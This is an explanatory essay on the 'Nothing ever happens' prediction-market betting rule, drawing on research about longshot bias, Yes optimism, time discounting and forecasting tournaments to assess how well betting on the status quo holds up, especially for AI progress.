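# "Nothing Ever Happens": betting on the status quo, and how far the rule holds for AI

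## The slogan and the betting rule

"Nothing ever happens" is an internet catchphrase, usually a reply to news that a war, a coup or a market crash is on the way. It is also a rule for betting on prediction markets, where people trade on whether some event will occur. Followers of the rule bet that it won't. They reason that dramatic outcomes attract too much money, which makes bets against them cheap.

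People who repeat the slogan may mean that most questions on prediction markets end in No, that a bet on No costs less than it is worth, or that the world will go on much as before. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, and people can easily treat evidence for one as if it settled another. Someone who expects AI to remake the economy has to reject the claim about the world, but can accept that most markets end in No, and can profit from betting on No if it is underpriced.

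### How the markets work

On Polymarket, which runs on blockchain contracts and real money, traders buy Yes or No shares in a question at a price between $0 and $1. Once the answer is known, the market resolves, or settles, as Yes or No under written rules. Each winning share pays $1 and each losing share pays nothing. The rules can be fussy. Fortune (2024) explained that the 2024 presidential market would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the election for the same candidate, and would otherwise stay open until the inauguration. The Yes and No prices add up to about $1 (Parry, *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, 2026), so traders read a Yes price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the research group ACDC counted 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4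 billion wagered.

Manifold works in much the same way but with play money, so traders can't lose real money on a bad bet. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading shares, and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. The betting rule there can only be advice to forecast lower probabilities.

### From a message board to a trading bot

The earliest post cited in Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* is from 26 July 2014. In it, an anonymous user of /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan, complained of boredom and begged God to make something happen. The meme catalogue dates the phrase to "at least as early as" that month, and the Daily Dot also dates its regular use on the board to around 2014. The phrase could be older, and because its words are so ordinary, there may be no reliable date for its coinage.

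On /pol/ the phrase meant that no major event had happened in decades and that none would. Ten years later it became a joke about betting. On 5 April 2024, after Iran's defence minister announced a coming attack on Israel, an X user posted an AI-generated picture of a muscular man at a casino in a "Nothing ever happens" shirt, captioned "I'm all in". Iran attacked about a week later, and the same user joked about being 200k in debt. According to Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens*, the image spread most in August 2024, when another Iranian attack did not come when expected and a stock-market slump reversed.

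By the spring of 2025 the phrase had reached investors. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* recommended the attitude to readers of a financial newsletter, and pointed to a Polymarket trader who had made about $2.1 million betting No on almost everything. One big winner is weak evidence for the rule, because with so many traders on the platform, a few will win big using nearly any rule.

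On 12 April 2026, Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a free trading program named Nothing Ever Happens. It buys No at 65 cents or less on standalone, non-sports Polymarket markets. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket, and its creator keeps losing money* reported his pitch that there is no need to predict the future when 73.4% of Polymarket's markets resolve No. Polymarket's accuracy page listed the share as 73.3% at the time, and by August Polymarket put it at 73.8%.

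The code carries the disclaimer "For entertainment only, use at your own risk", and Crispin warned followers not to expect profits. The bot's results are unclear. Protos reported losses in its headline but gave no figure for them, and the only balance in the article, $2,859, comes from a dashboard that was mostly for demonstration. Without a list of the bot's purchases, their prices and their results, its record isn't evidence for or against the rule.

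### The break-even price

If No wins with probability *q* and a No share costs *p*, the buyer earns *q* − *p* on average.

Suppose No wins 73.3% of the time in the markets a trader buys. At 75 cents, a winning share earns 25 cents and a losing share costs 75, so the average result is 0.733 × 25 − 0.267 × 75, a loss of 1.7 cents per share. At 65 cents, the average is a gain of 8.3 cents, or nearly 13% of the money staked. The profit on winning 75-cent shares therefore doesn't cover the losing bets, though Protos claims it "barely covers" them. Crispin correctly told followers that the bot has to buy below 73 cents in the long run.

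The bot can't count on winning 73.3% of the time, because that figure is an average over the whole platform, including many markets where No costs 97 or 99 cents. A bot that pays at most 65 cents never buys those. It buys only where other traders give the event at least a 35% chance, and if their estimates are at all informed, the event will happen more often in those markets than elsewhere. If No wins only 60% of the time there, each share bought at 65 cents loses 5 cents on average.

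The bot's design still has some merit. Crispin said that it checks for new markets with No near 50 cents, and the price in a market that opened an hour ago may not reflect anybody's considered view. A base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past, could then be a better guide than the price. But the bot doesn't take the question's wording into account, and whoever sells it No at 50 cents may have read the question closely.

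### Why so many questions end in No

Much of the 73.3% comes from the way platforms write their questions. If a platform lists a ten-candidate election as ten questions, one for each candidate, one will settle as Yes and nine as No. That is a No rate of 90%, even though one of the candidates was certain to win.

A market on the AI company Anthropic's stock-market debut shows why such a rate doesn't guarantee a trader a profit. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* split the possible valuations into seven brackets, each with its own Yes and No shares. If the company listed, exactly one bracket would win. At the prices on the page, one No share in every bracket cost $6.13 in total, and the six winning shares would have paid $6. The buyer would have been right on 86% of the bets and lost 13 cents whichever bracket won.

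Most of the platform's contracts belong to questions with several possible outcomes. *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses* examined 108,861 resolved contracts, of which 93,876, or 86%, were of this type. The statistic that inspired Crispin's bot therefore mostly describes contracts that the bot doesn't trade.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 86% holds across the platform and every multi-outcome question has four candidates and one winner, No wins 75% of those contracts. Standalone markets would then need a No rate of about 63% to bring the total to 73.3%. With five candidates, No wins 80% of the multi-outcome contracts, and the standalone rate falls to about 31%. The true mix is surely messier than either case, but because the platform-wide figure fits both rates, a bettor can't use it to decide whether to pay 65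 cents for No.

Deadlines also increase the number of questions that resolve No. If a platform asks whether a minister will resign by the end of March, by the end of April and so on through December, and the minister resigns in August, five of the ten questions resolve No even though the minister resigned.

### Polymarket's markets in nothing

Polymarket also lets people bet on the slogan. Each "Nothing Ever Happens" market lists several events and resolves Yes only if none of them occurs before the deadline. Someone who believes the slogan therefore buys Yes, and each month in which none of the events occurs adds a Yes to the platform's statistics.

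An early edition ran to 30 April 2025 and had about $1 million in volume, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Its events included ceasefires in Ukraine and Gaza and the departures of the American defence secretary and the Turkish president. The kinds of events that count have changed between editions. In June 2025 the list on Struct included a win for Zohran Mamdani in New York's Democratic primary for mayor, but by November it had a Mamdani defeat in the general election instead. The November list also included the US government staying shut down, which is a continuation of the status quo. In these markets, "something happens" roughly means that one of the surprises chosen by the editors comes true.

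The bet that nothing would happen won in July 2025, when the market closed at 100% Yes according to Orrery, another tracking site. It won again in November, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Under that month's terms, it lost in June, because the list of events included Israeli or American military action against Iran, and both countries bombed Iran that month.

Two special editions ran to 31 March 2026. The US Strike edition, whose terms appear in Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens*, would fail if the United States struck Iran, Colombia, Mexico or Cuba, or struck Venezuela again. Protos reports that it failed after American military action. Protos also lists the Jerome Powell edition as a loser, apparently by mistake. That market would fail only if Powell stopped being chair of the Federal Reserve, faced federal charges or was arrested by the deadline. The trades on Struct include sales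 of Yes at 99.9 cents, which makes sense only if none of these things had happened. *Recent Developments in Jerome Powell's Tenure and Market Sentiment* (Miller, 2026) reports that Powell was still chair on 30 April and that the Justice Department's investigation was over.

The annual edition for 2026 opened on 6 January. Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) gives thirteen conditions, any one of which would sink it by 31 December:

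- Donald Trump ceases to be president, or acquires Greenland
- Xi Jinping leaves power, or China invades Taiwan
- the United States invades Iran, or the Iranian regime falls
- Russia invades a NATO country
- Republicans hold the presidency and both houses of Congress, with a supermajority in the Senate
- Bitcoin reaches $1 million or falls to $10,000
- Jeffrey Epstein turns out to be alive
- an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or more, a volcanic eruption of at least 6 on the standard explosivity index, or a meteor strike of at least 250 kilotons

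In mid-March, PolyPulse's *Nothing Ever Happens* put the price of "nothing" at 49.5%. It was 56% when Protos wrote about Crispin's bot and 82% in late August, when none of the conditions had been met. The price rose partly because each passing month left less time for any of them to be met.

A price near 50% can be consistent with the slogan. If thirteen independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.95^13, or about 51%. A trader could reasonably bet No on all thirteen and still think the chance of none happening that year is about even. By August the price implied an average chance of only about 1.5% for each event over the remaining four months.

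Winning the bet doesn't show that nothing important happened, either. According to a copy of Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* from when the price was 68%, American air strikes on Iranian targets and the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not met the market's conditions, which require an invasion or the fall of the regime. Holders of Yes shares were still on course to be paid.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

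Writers sometimes use psychology to explain the appeal of betting No, but the terms get confused. *Status-quo bias* is a tendency to prefer or keep an option because it is the current one. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in their 1988 paper, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. In one of their experiments, subjects imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some subjects read that the inheritance was in cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and would cost almost nothing to move. Across this and similar scenarios, subjects were more likely to choose an option when it was the existing arrangement, and this advantage grew with the number of alternatives.

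The experiment measured what people choose, not what they forecast, whereas a bettor who appeals to the status quo needs to know how often things change. If 95 out of 100 leaders in a given position stay in office for the year, a forecaster who gives the next one a 95% chance is using a base rate, which requires no attachment to the leader. People might prefer the status quo or novelty regardless of how fast the world changes.

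The psychological finding could count against the betting rule. If traders carried a status-quo bias into their forecasts, they would pay too much for No, and buying it would lose money. The rule depends on traders making the opposite error and paying too much for long shots (the favourite-longshot bias) or for Yes shares in general (Yes optimism). We can only tell whether they do by comparing prices with outcomes.

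## What trading records show about the price of unlikely events

### Cheap shares on Kalshi

Kalshi is a federally licensed American exchange that works much like Polymarket. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compares what buyers paid for 46,282 of its contracts with what they got back, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. On average, people who bought shares for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

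Researchers have found since at least the 1940s that bets on horses show a favourite-longshot bias, meaning that longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced. The pricing errors can be small. A 5-cent share that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, although its price is only 2 points too high. A 95-cent share that wins 98% of the time is priced 3 points too low and earns only about 3% on average. Bettors can therefore lose a large percentage of their stakes on longshots while the people who bet against them earn only a small percentage on theirs.

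The bias may be weakening, but the evidence is thin. In Bürgi and colleagues' yearly estimates, it was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024. However, the bias was at its strongest of the five years in 2024, and its strength in 2022 was similar to that in early 2025.

The bias applies to low-priced shares on either side, so this evidence doesn't show that No is generally underpriced. If Yes costs 95 cents, No is the longshot, and the bias is a reason to avoid it. Bürgi and colleagues counted both sides of every contract, so their low-priced shares include many No shares.

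They also fitted a line to the profits on Yes shares alone. Across all contracts, a Yes buyer's expected profit before fees is about −1.74 + 0.034 × the price, with both in cents. Buyers therefore lose money on average below about 51 cents and make money above it, which is almost exactly what we'd expect if traders overpaid for longshots and had no particular preference for Yes.

The results differ by type of contract. When several outcomes compete and only one can win, the fitted profit on Yes is negative at every price. For events with a single contract, such as whether the government will shut down this year, it turns positive above about 13 cents. At 50 cents the Yes buyer gains about 1.7 cents, and the No buyer loses as much. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to noisy data, and the 13-cent figure is especially imprecise. But single-contract markets are the ones Crispin's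 bot trades, and on Kalshi they seem to have been a poor place to look for underpriced No shares.

### Three averages for Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a settled market, it calculates the return, before fees, from holding the share until the market settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each market had equal weight. They lost 19.35% when each dollar had equal weight, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The same purchases gained 4.1% when related markets were grouped under their parent event and each event had equal weight.

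Longshots can show an average gain or an average loss depending on how the average is calculated, because some events contain many markets. Suppose one event has a single market, where longshots gain 20%, and another has nine markets, where they lose 10%. The average over the ten markets is a loss of 7%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 5%. If bettors put nearly all their money into the second event, the return per dollar is close to −10%. Polymarket's records show a similar pattern, with longshots doing worse in events with many markets, and worse still in the events where people spend most on them.

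Purchases at 90 cents or more made money under all three methods, but never as much as 1%. The returns vary a lot by category:

| Category | Below 10 cents, markets equal | Below 10 cents, dollars equal | 90 cents or more, markets equal | 90 cents or more, dollars equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% | −19.4% | +0.28% | +0.83% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.82% | +0.85% |
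| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

The Politics results are solid, since all four confidence intervals exclude zero. Tech, the category most likely to include questions about AI companies, shows the same pattern, but it is small and its dollar-weighted longshot loss could be due to chance. Sports makes up about half of all the markets and doesn't show the bias. Its longshot gains could also be due to chance, and the dollar-weighted estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −75% to +111%.

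As on Kalshi, the longshots here include cheap No shares. The largest pricing errors are at mid-range prices. Shares that cost 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, and shares that cost 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. If No shares behave like the average share, a bot that buys No at any price up to 65 cents would make money on those bought at 60 to 65 cents and lose money on those bought at 35 to 40.

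### Why people overpay for longshots

One explanation is that people overestimate small chances. In Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi, traders disagree with each other, and their average belief is slightly too close to 50%. Shifting that belief 9% of the way from the true chance to 50% is enough to fit the data, which means the average trader gives an event with a true chance of 5% about a 9% chance. Without this shift, the model can't explain why even traders who post their own offers lose money on cheap shares.

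Another explanation is that some people like lottery-style bets and knowingly pay extra for them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for such people in Polymarket's records and found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases. But these accounts lost 22% on those purchases and everyone else lost 20%, so the losses don't come from a small group of enthusiasts. The records also fit poorly with the misjudgement explanation, which predicts the clearest errors at the extremes, while Polymarket's are in the middle. Nor does misjudgement explain why Sports is different.

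### Yes against No

A direct test of the betting rule has to separate Yes bets from No bets. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) did this in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, using 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026. They compared "single-name" markets, which concern one person or company, with markets on broad quantities such as inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. In a typical single-name market, people bet on whether Jeff Bezos will attend the Super Bowl, or whether an executive will say a certain word on an earnings call.

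In single-name markets, Yes shares were overpriced at every price level, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The gap was widest in the middle of the range, where Yes shares priced in the forties won only 37% of the time. This Yes optimism goes beyond the favourite-longshot bias, which would have made Yes shares at 70 or 80 cents bargains. The average gap was 0.2 points in the broad markets, 3.1 in entertainment and 1.1 in politics, though the politics figure has a wide margin of error. Jonathan Becker's earlier work on Kalshi, which Bartlett and O'Hara cite, also found that Yes shares did worse than No shares across the price range.

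Some of the money that Yes buyers lost went to *makers*, the traders who post offers for others, called *takers*, to accept. Makers in single-name markets won on 63.4% of contracts. They earned 16.34 cents on a win and lost 23.13 cents on a loss, for a net gain of 1.91 cents per contract before fees.

The makers' return differs from the return on betting No, because makers also hold Yes whenever a taker wants No. The paper's totals allow a closer estimate. Makers who sold Yes, and therefore held No, gained $9.91 million, and takers who bought No gained $5.32 million. Together they gained $15.2 million on about 240 million contracts, or a little over 6 cents per No share. The same calculation for the broad markets gives 1.4 cents.

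The rule's followers have a good case in single-name markets, but an ordinary No buyer shouldn't expect to make 6 cents a share. The total depends heavily on a few huge markets. Makers earned $1.18 million from one on whether Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl. The total also includes the profits of traders who knew something others didn't. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers bought No. In another market, on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings interview, an executive said "Warner Brothers" and the Yes price reached about 90 cents. Traders who had read the rules, which required the exact phrase, then bought No until Yes fell below 40 cents.

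Better-informed traders can also be on the Yes side, which helps explain why competition hasn't closed the gap. A trader who offers Yes will sometimes sell it to someone who knows that the event is about to happen. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that a market maker who only sold Yes would have made an average profit of $661 per market, with a standard deviation of $35,722. The worst fifth of markets for this strategy had all settled Yes. Market makers who traded both sides earned less than half as much per market, but with less than a third of the variation.

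The bias in single-name markets has also grown as the exchange has grown. Through 2024, takers in these markets picked the losing side about as often as expected by chance. By early 2026, they did so 10 to 18 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

On Manifold, which uses play money, a 2026 study found that 36% of markets resolved Yes and that early prices were about 8 points too high. Of 4,215 markets about AI, 31.8% resolved Yes, but without their prices, this base rate can't show whether No was a good buy. The author also acknowledges that the sample was selected using information from after the early prices. A trader at the time couldn't have picked out the same markets, and the selection may have produced part of the 8-point gap.

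### Why distant events look overpriced

In a market that takes years to settle, Yes can cost far more than the event's probability even if every trader knows the probability. No buyers have to pay now and wait for their money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, express this as

price = expected payout × discount

where the discount is a factor of 1 or less that shrinks as the wait gets longer. It covers what the money could have earned elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having it, and the risk that something goes wrong with the platform.

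Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and traders want a return of 5% a year. A No share pays 99 cents on average, so it is worth 0.99 ÷ 1.05, or 94.3 cents, if the market settles in one year, and 0.99 ÷ 1.05⁵, or about 77.6 cents, if it settles in five. Since the Yes and No prices add up to $1, Yes can trade near 6% in the one-year market and near 22% in the five-year market before buying No earns traders the return they want.

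Yes prices get high in the first place partly because the two sides put up different amounts of money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) takes this point from the economist Werner Antweiler. Suppose that Yes costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 22 cents expects to make 2 cents on 20, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks it is worth 18 cents also expects to make 2 cents, but must spend 80 cents on No, a return of 2.5%. If the market takes a year to settle and both could earn 5% elsewhere, only the first trader will bet. When Yes costs 80 cents, No costs 20 and its buyers get the higher return. The prices of distant events therefore drift towards 50% from both ends.

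Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 2013 in more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but further from it, unlikely events were priced too high and likely ones too low, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points according to Maresca's summary.

Gebele and Matthes tried to measure how much of the effect is payment for waiting. They took Polymarket markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, estimated the discount for each length of time before settlement, and corrected the prices for it. The correction removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for near-certain shares to look cheaper the further they were from settlement. I lean towards the lower end of that range because the researchers dropped markets that later reversed sharply, which are the ones where a seemingly safe bet went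 wrong. They acknowledge that any real doubt left in the prices would make their discount too large.

Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" is a good example, because hardly any trader can have thought Yes likely. No cost about 96 cents for months. Buyers at that price who held to settlement earned about 4.2%, and well-timed buyers made about 5.5%. Savings accounts and Treasury bills paid roughly 4% a year, so No at 96 cents offered an ordinary return, and Yes could trade at 4 cents without anyone believing the Second Coming had a 4% chance.

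Eric Neyman, in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), suggested that people who bought Yes in Polymarket's market on Christ's return were betting on other traders' need for cash. If No holders want their money for another market before the year ends, they have to sell, which pushes No down and Yes up. Someone who bought Yes at 3 cents could then sell it for more before the market resolved. If Neyman is right, the price partly reflected how badly traders expected Polymarket's users to want cash later in the year.

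### Interest on open positions

Both big exchanges now pay interest to traders while they hold positions. Kalshi began in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% a year on selected long-dated markets. In the example above, traders who want 5% a year and receive 4% in interest need only about 1% a year from the price. No is then worth about 98 cents in the one-year market and 94 cents in the five-year market. The Yes price can therefore be as high as about 2% in the one-year market, down from 6%, and about 6% in the five-year market, down from 22%.

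The interest doesn't fully replace a savings account. The exchanges pay it on the current value of the position, so it shrinks if the price falls, and a trader who loses the bet still loses the stake. Few long markets have run from start to finish under the new terms, so Maresca simulated some with language models as the traders. In the simulations, interest removed about 83% of the accuracy lost to a two-year wait and raised the share of their wealth the models put into the market from 17% to 62%. But even without interest, the wait distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than Page and Clemen found among people, so the models may be a poor guide to how human traders respond.

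### What remains after waiting, fees and risk

Waiting for a payout can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues used only prices from the last ten days before a market closed, and at 5% a year a ten-day wait costs about an eighth of a cent per dollar. Their fitted loss on a 5-cent Yes share is about 1.6 cents. In some Polymarket events with several candidates, traders can pool the money behind their bets, which makes it cheaper to bet against longshots. If tied-up money were the main problem, longshots should lose less in those events, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they lost more, 7.8% against 5.9% with markets weighted equally and 25.8% against 9.8% with dollars weighted equally. The events differ in other ways too, so this isn't decisive.

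Fees take a larger share of the profit in short markets. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers 7% of *p* × (1 − *p*) per share, where *p* is the price in dollars. The fee on a 62-cent No share was about 1.6 cents, roughly a quarter of the average gain in single-name markets. A fee of that size would exceed the 1.4-cent gain in the broad markets.

Returns also depend on how the trader buys. On Polymarket, with each market weighted equally, people who offered to buy a share at 90 cents or more and waited for a seller earned 0.64%, while those who accepted a seller's price lost 0.46%. Someone who buys near-certain No shares immediately could therefore lose money even before fees, though both groups show a small profit when results are weighted by dollars.

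The strategy is also risky. Makers on Kalshi who bought shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. A bettor would need around 650 independent bets for the expected profit to be twice its standard error, and bets on related news aren't independent. Sometimes there is also little to buy. In the inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues use as an example, the best offer of No was at 72 cents and was limited to $16.80.

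## What forecasting tournaments and past AI forecasts show

Prices on an exchange reflect fees, waiting time and a taste for gambling as well as people's beliefs. Forecasting tournaments score stated probabilities, as Metaculus does, which removes most of those other influences. They therefore test more directly whether people expect too much change or too little.

### Starting from a base rate

In 2011 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. They called its most accurate members superforecasters. Superforecasters look up the base rate before thinking about what makes a case special, a habit that resembles the slogan.

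Suppose the question is whether a government will lose a confidence vote, and 4 of the last 50 governments to face one lost. The base rate is 8%, or odds of 4 to 46. Then a coalition partner announces that it will vote against the government. If such announcements are ten times as common before votes that governments lose as before votes they survive, the odds become 40 to 46, or about 47%. Someone who always answers No would ignore the announcement. The base rate can also favour Yes, as when a company has released a new phone every September for a decade.

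Always answering No scores fairly well. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. If 10 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who puts 0% on everything averages 0.10, and one who puts 10% on everything averages 0.09. A forecaster who puts 40% on 15 riskier questions, 6 of which resolve Yes, and 5% on the other 85 averages about 0.074. Picking out the riskier questions improves the score more than replacing 0% with the base rate does.

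The evidence that favoring the status quo itself improves accuracy is suggestive but not conclusive. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, by a member of the Good Judgment Project, lists "favor the status quo" as its first tool and credits a blogger who had noticed that doing so beat most other forecasters, but this is one participant's recollection. A randomised trial found that a training module called CHAMPS KNOW improved accuracy, according to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a 2022 recruitment notice from Tetlock's team. The C stands for comparison classes, which is another name for using base rates, but the module also teaches several other things, so the trial doesn't show how much this part contributed.

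Superforecasters also try not to overreact to news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example in which they barely changed their forecasts without a signal from the Federal Reserve, and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in choosing flattering examples.

Metaculus still gives this advice to its own forecasting bots. Its write-up of a spring 2026 bot tournament includes the prompt those bots use for yes-or-no questions, which has stayed largely the same since 2024. A bot must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. It must then bear in mind that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That outcome can be Yes, and the prompt leaves room for a scenario in which things change.

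Metaculus gave the same prompt to 65 bots running different language models, so the tournament can't show whether that sentence helps. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports some indirect evidence from a survey of bot makers. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top 15 said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, against 7% of the bottom half. The correlation with score was 0.38 (p = 0.032). But the survey covered many features of the bots, so a correlation this strong could easily turn up by chance.

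### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. The recruitment notice offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade each other. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

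It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't resolve until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other participants will forecast, and those who come closest earn more. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. The forecasters they randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those they scored against real outcomes. That is encouraging, but reciprocal scoring doesn't reward a forecaster for being right about 2100 if everyone else is wrong.

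The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%. The medians for the AI experts, of whom there were only about 30, were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

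Some of that gap may come from who took part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, as quoted by readers in comments under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert median is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

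The very small numbers are also somewhat suspect. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the format would affect tournament participants less, which is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

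Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing views and ran little risk of being embarrassed by events. It fits the second explanation that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format. One wrote that comment threads were a bad place to resolve complicated disagreements, and another described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

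Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' median.

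### The questions that had resolved by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test on long texts.

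| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. A bettor who trusted the superforecasters and paid 97.7 cents for No would have needed about 42 other winning bets at that price to make up the loss.

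The strength of this evidence against the superforecasters depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given the four results together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depend heavily on the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. The institute also chose these four from a longer list of AI questions, and headline results tend to be the surprising ones.

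Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

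The review also contains the best evidence for the slogan in this research. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Such a rule does well on rare events that don't occur and on quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were about one or the other. A second rule, which extended the current trend, also matched or beat the individuals. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

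For AI, the two rules lead to very different forecasts. A 2022 forecast of no change in benchmark scores would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' guesses. The no-change rule does well on average because of the mix of questions, and someone who bets only on AI benchmarks faces a different mix.

None of this shows who is right about extinction. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. Even the extinction forecasts for 2030 will hardly help. The superforecasters put AI-caused extinction by then at 0.0001% and the experts at 0.02%. Someone who considers the two groups equally credible today should, if humanity survives to 2030, raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to about 50.005%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential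 Risk* that accuracy feedback comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for extinction are hard to find.

### Steinhardt's contest

The superforecasters' miss on MATH had a precedent. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he calls MATH and MMLU the two most notable benchmarks.

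The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. AI reached 50.3% by June 2022, roughly three years early. On MMLU, the forecasters expected a rise from 44% to 57% in the first year, and the actual score was 68%. Two of the four first-year results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, when only one in ten should. But progress was slower than the forecasters expected on the benchmark for image classifiers' resistance to deliberate tampering.

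Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a chance to learn from such a miss, because the MATH jump came just as the tournament was starting and they could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. The superforecasters still gave only a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that AI went on to reach. They stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't tell from their forecasts how they responded to the much more visible progress that followed.

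### Forecasts that overshot

Forecasts that AI would progress faster than it did are also easy to find. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still training them in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company had none that year.

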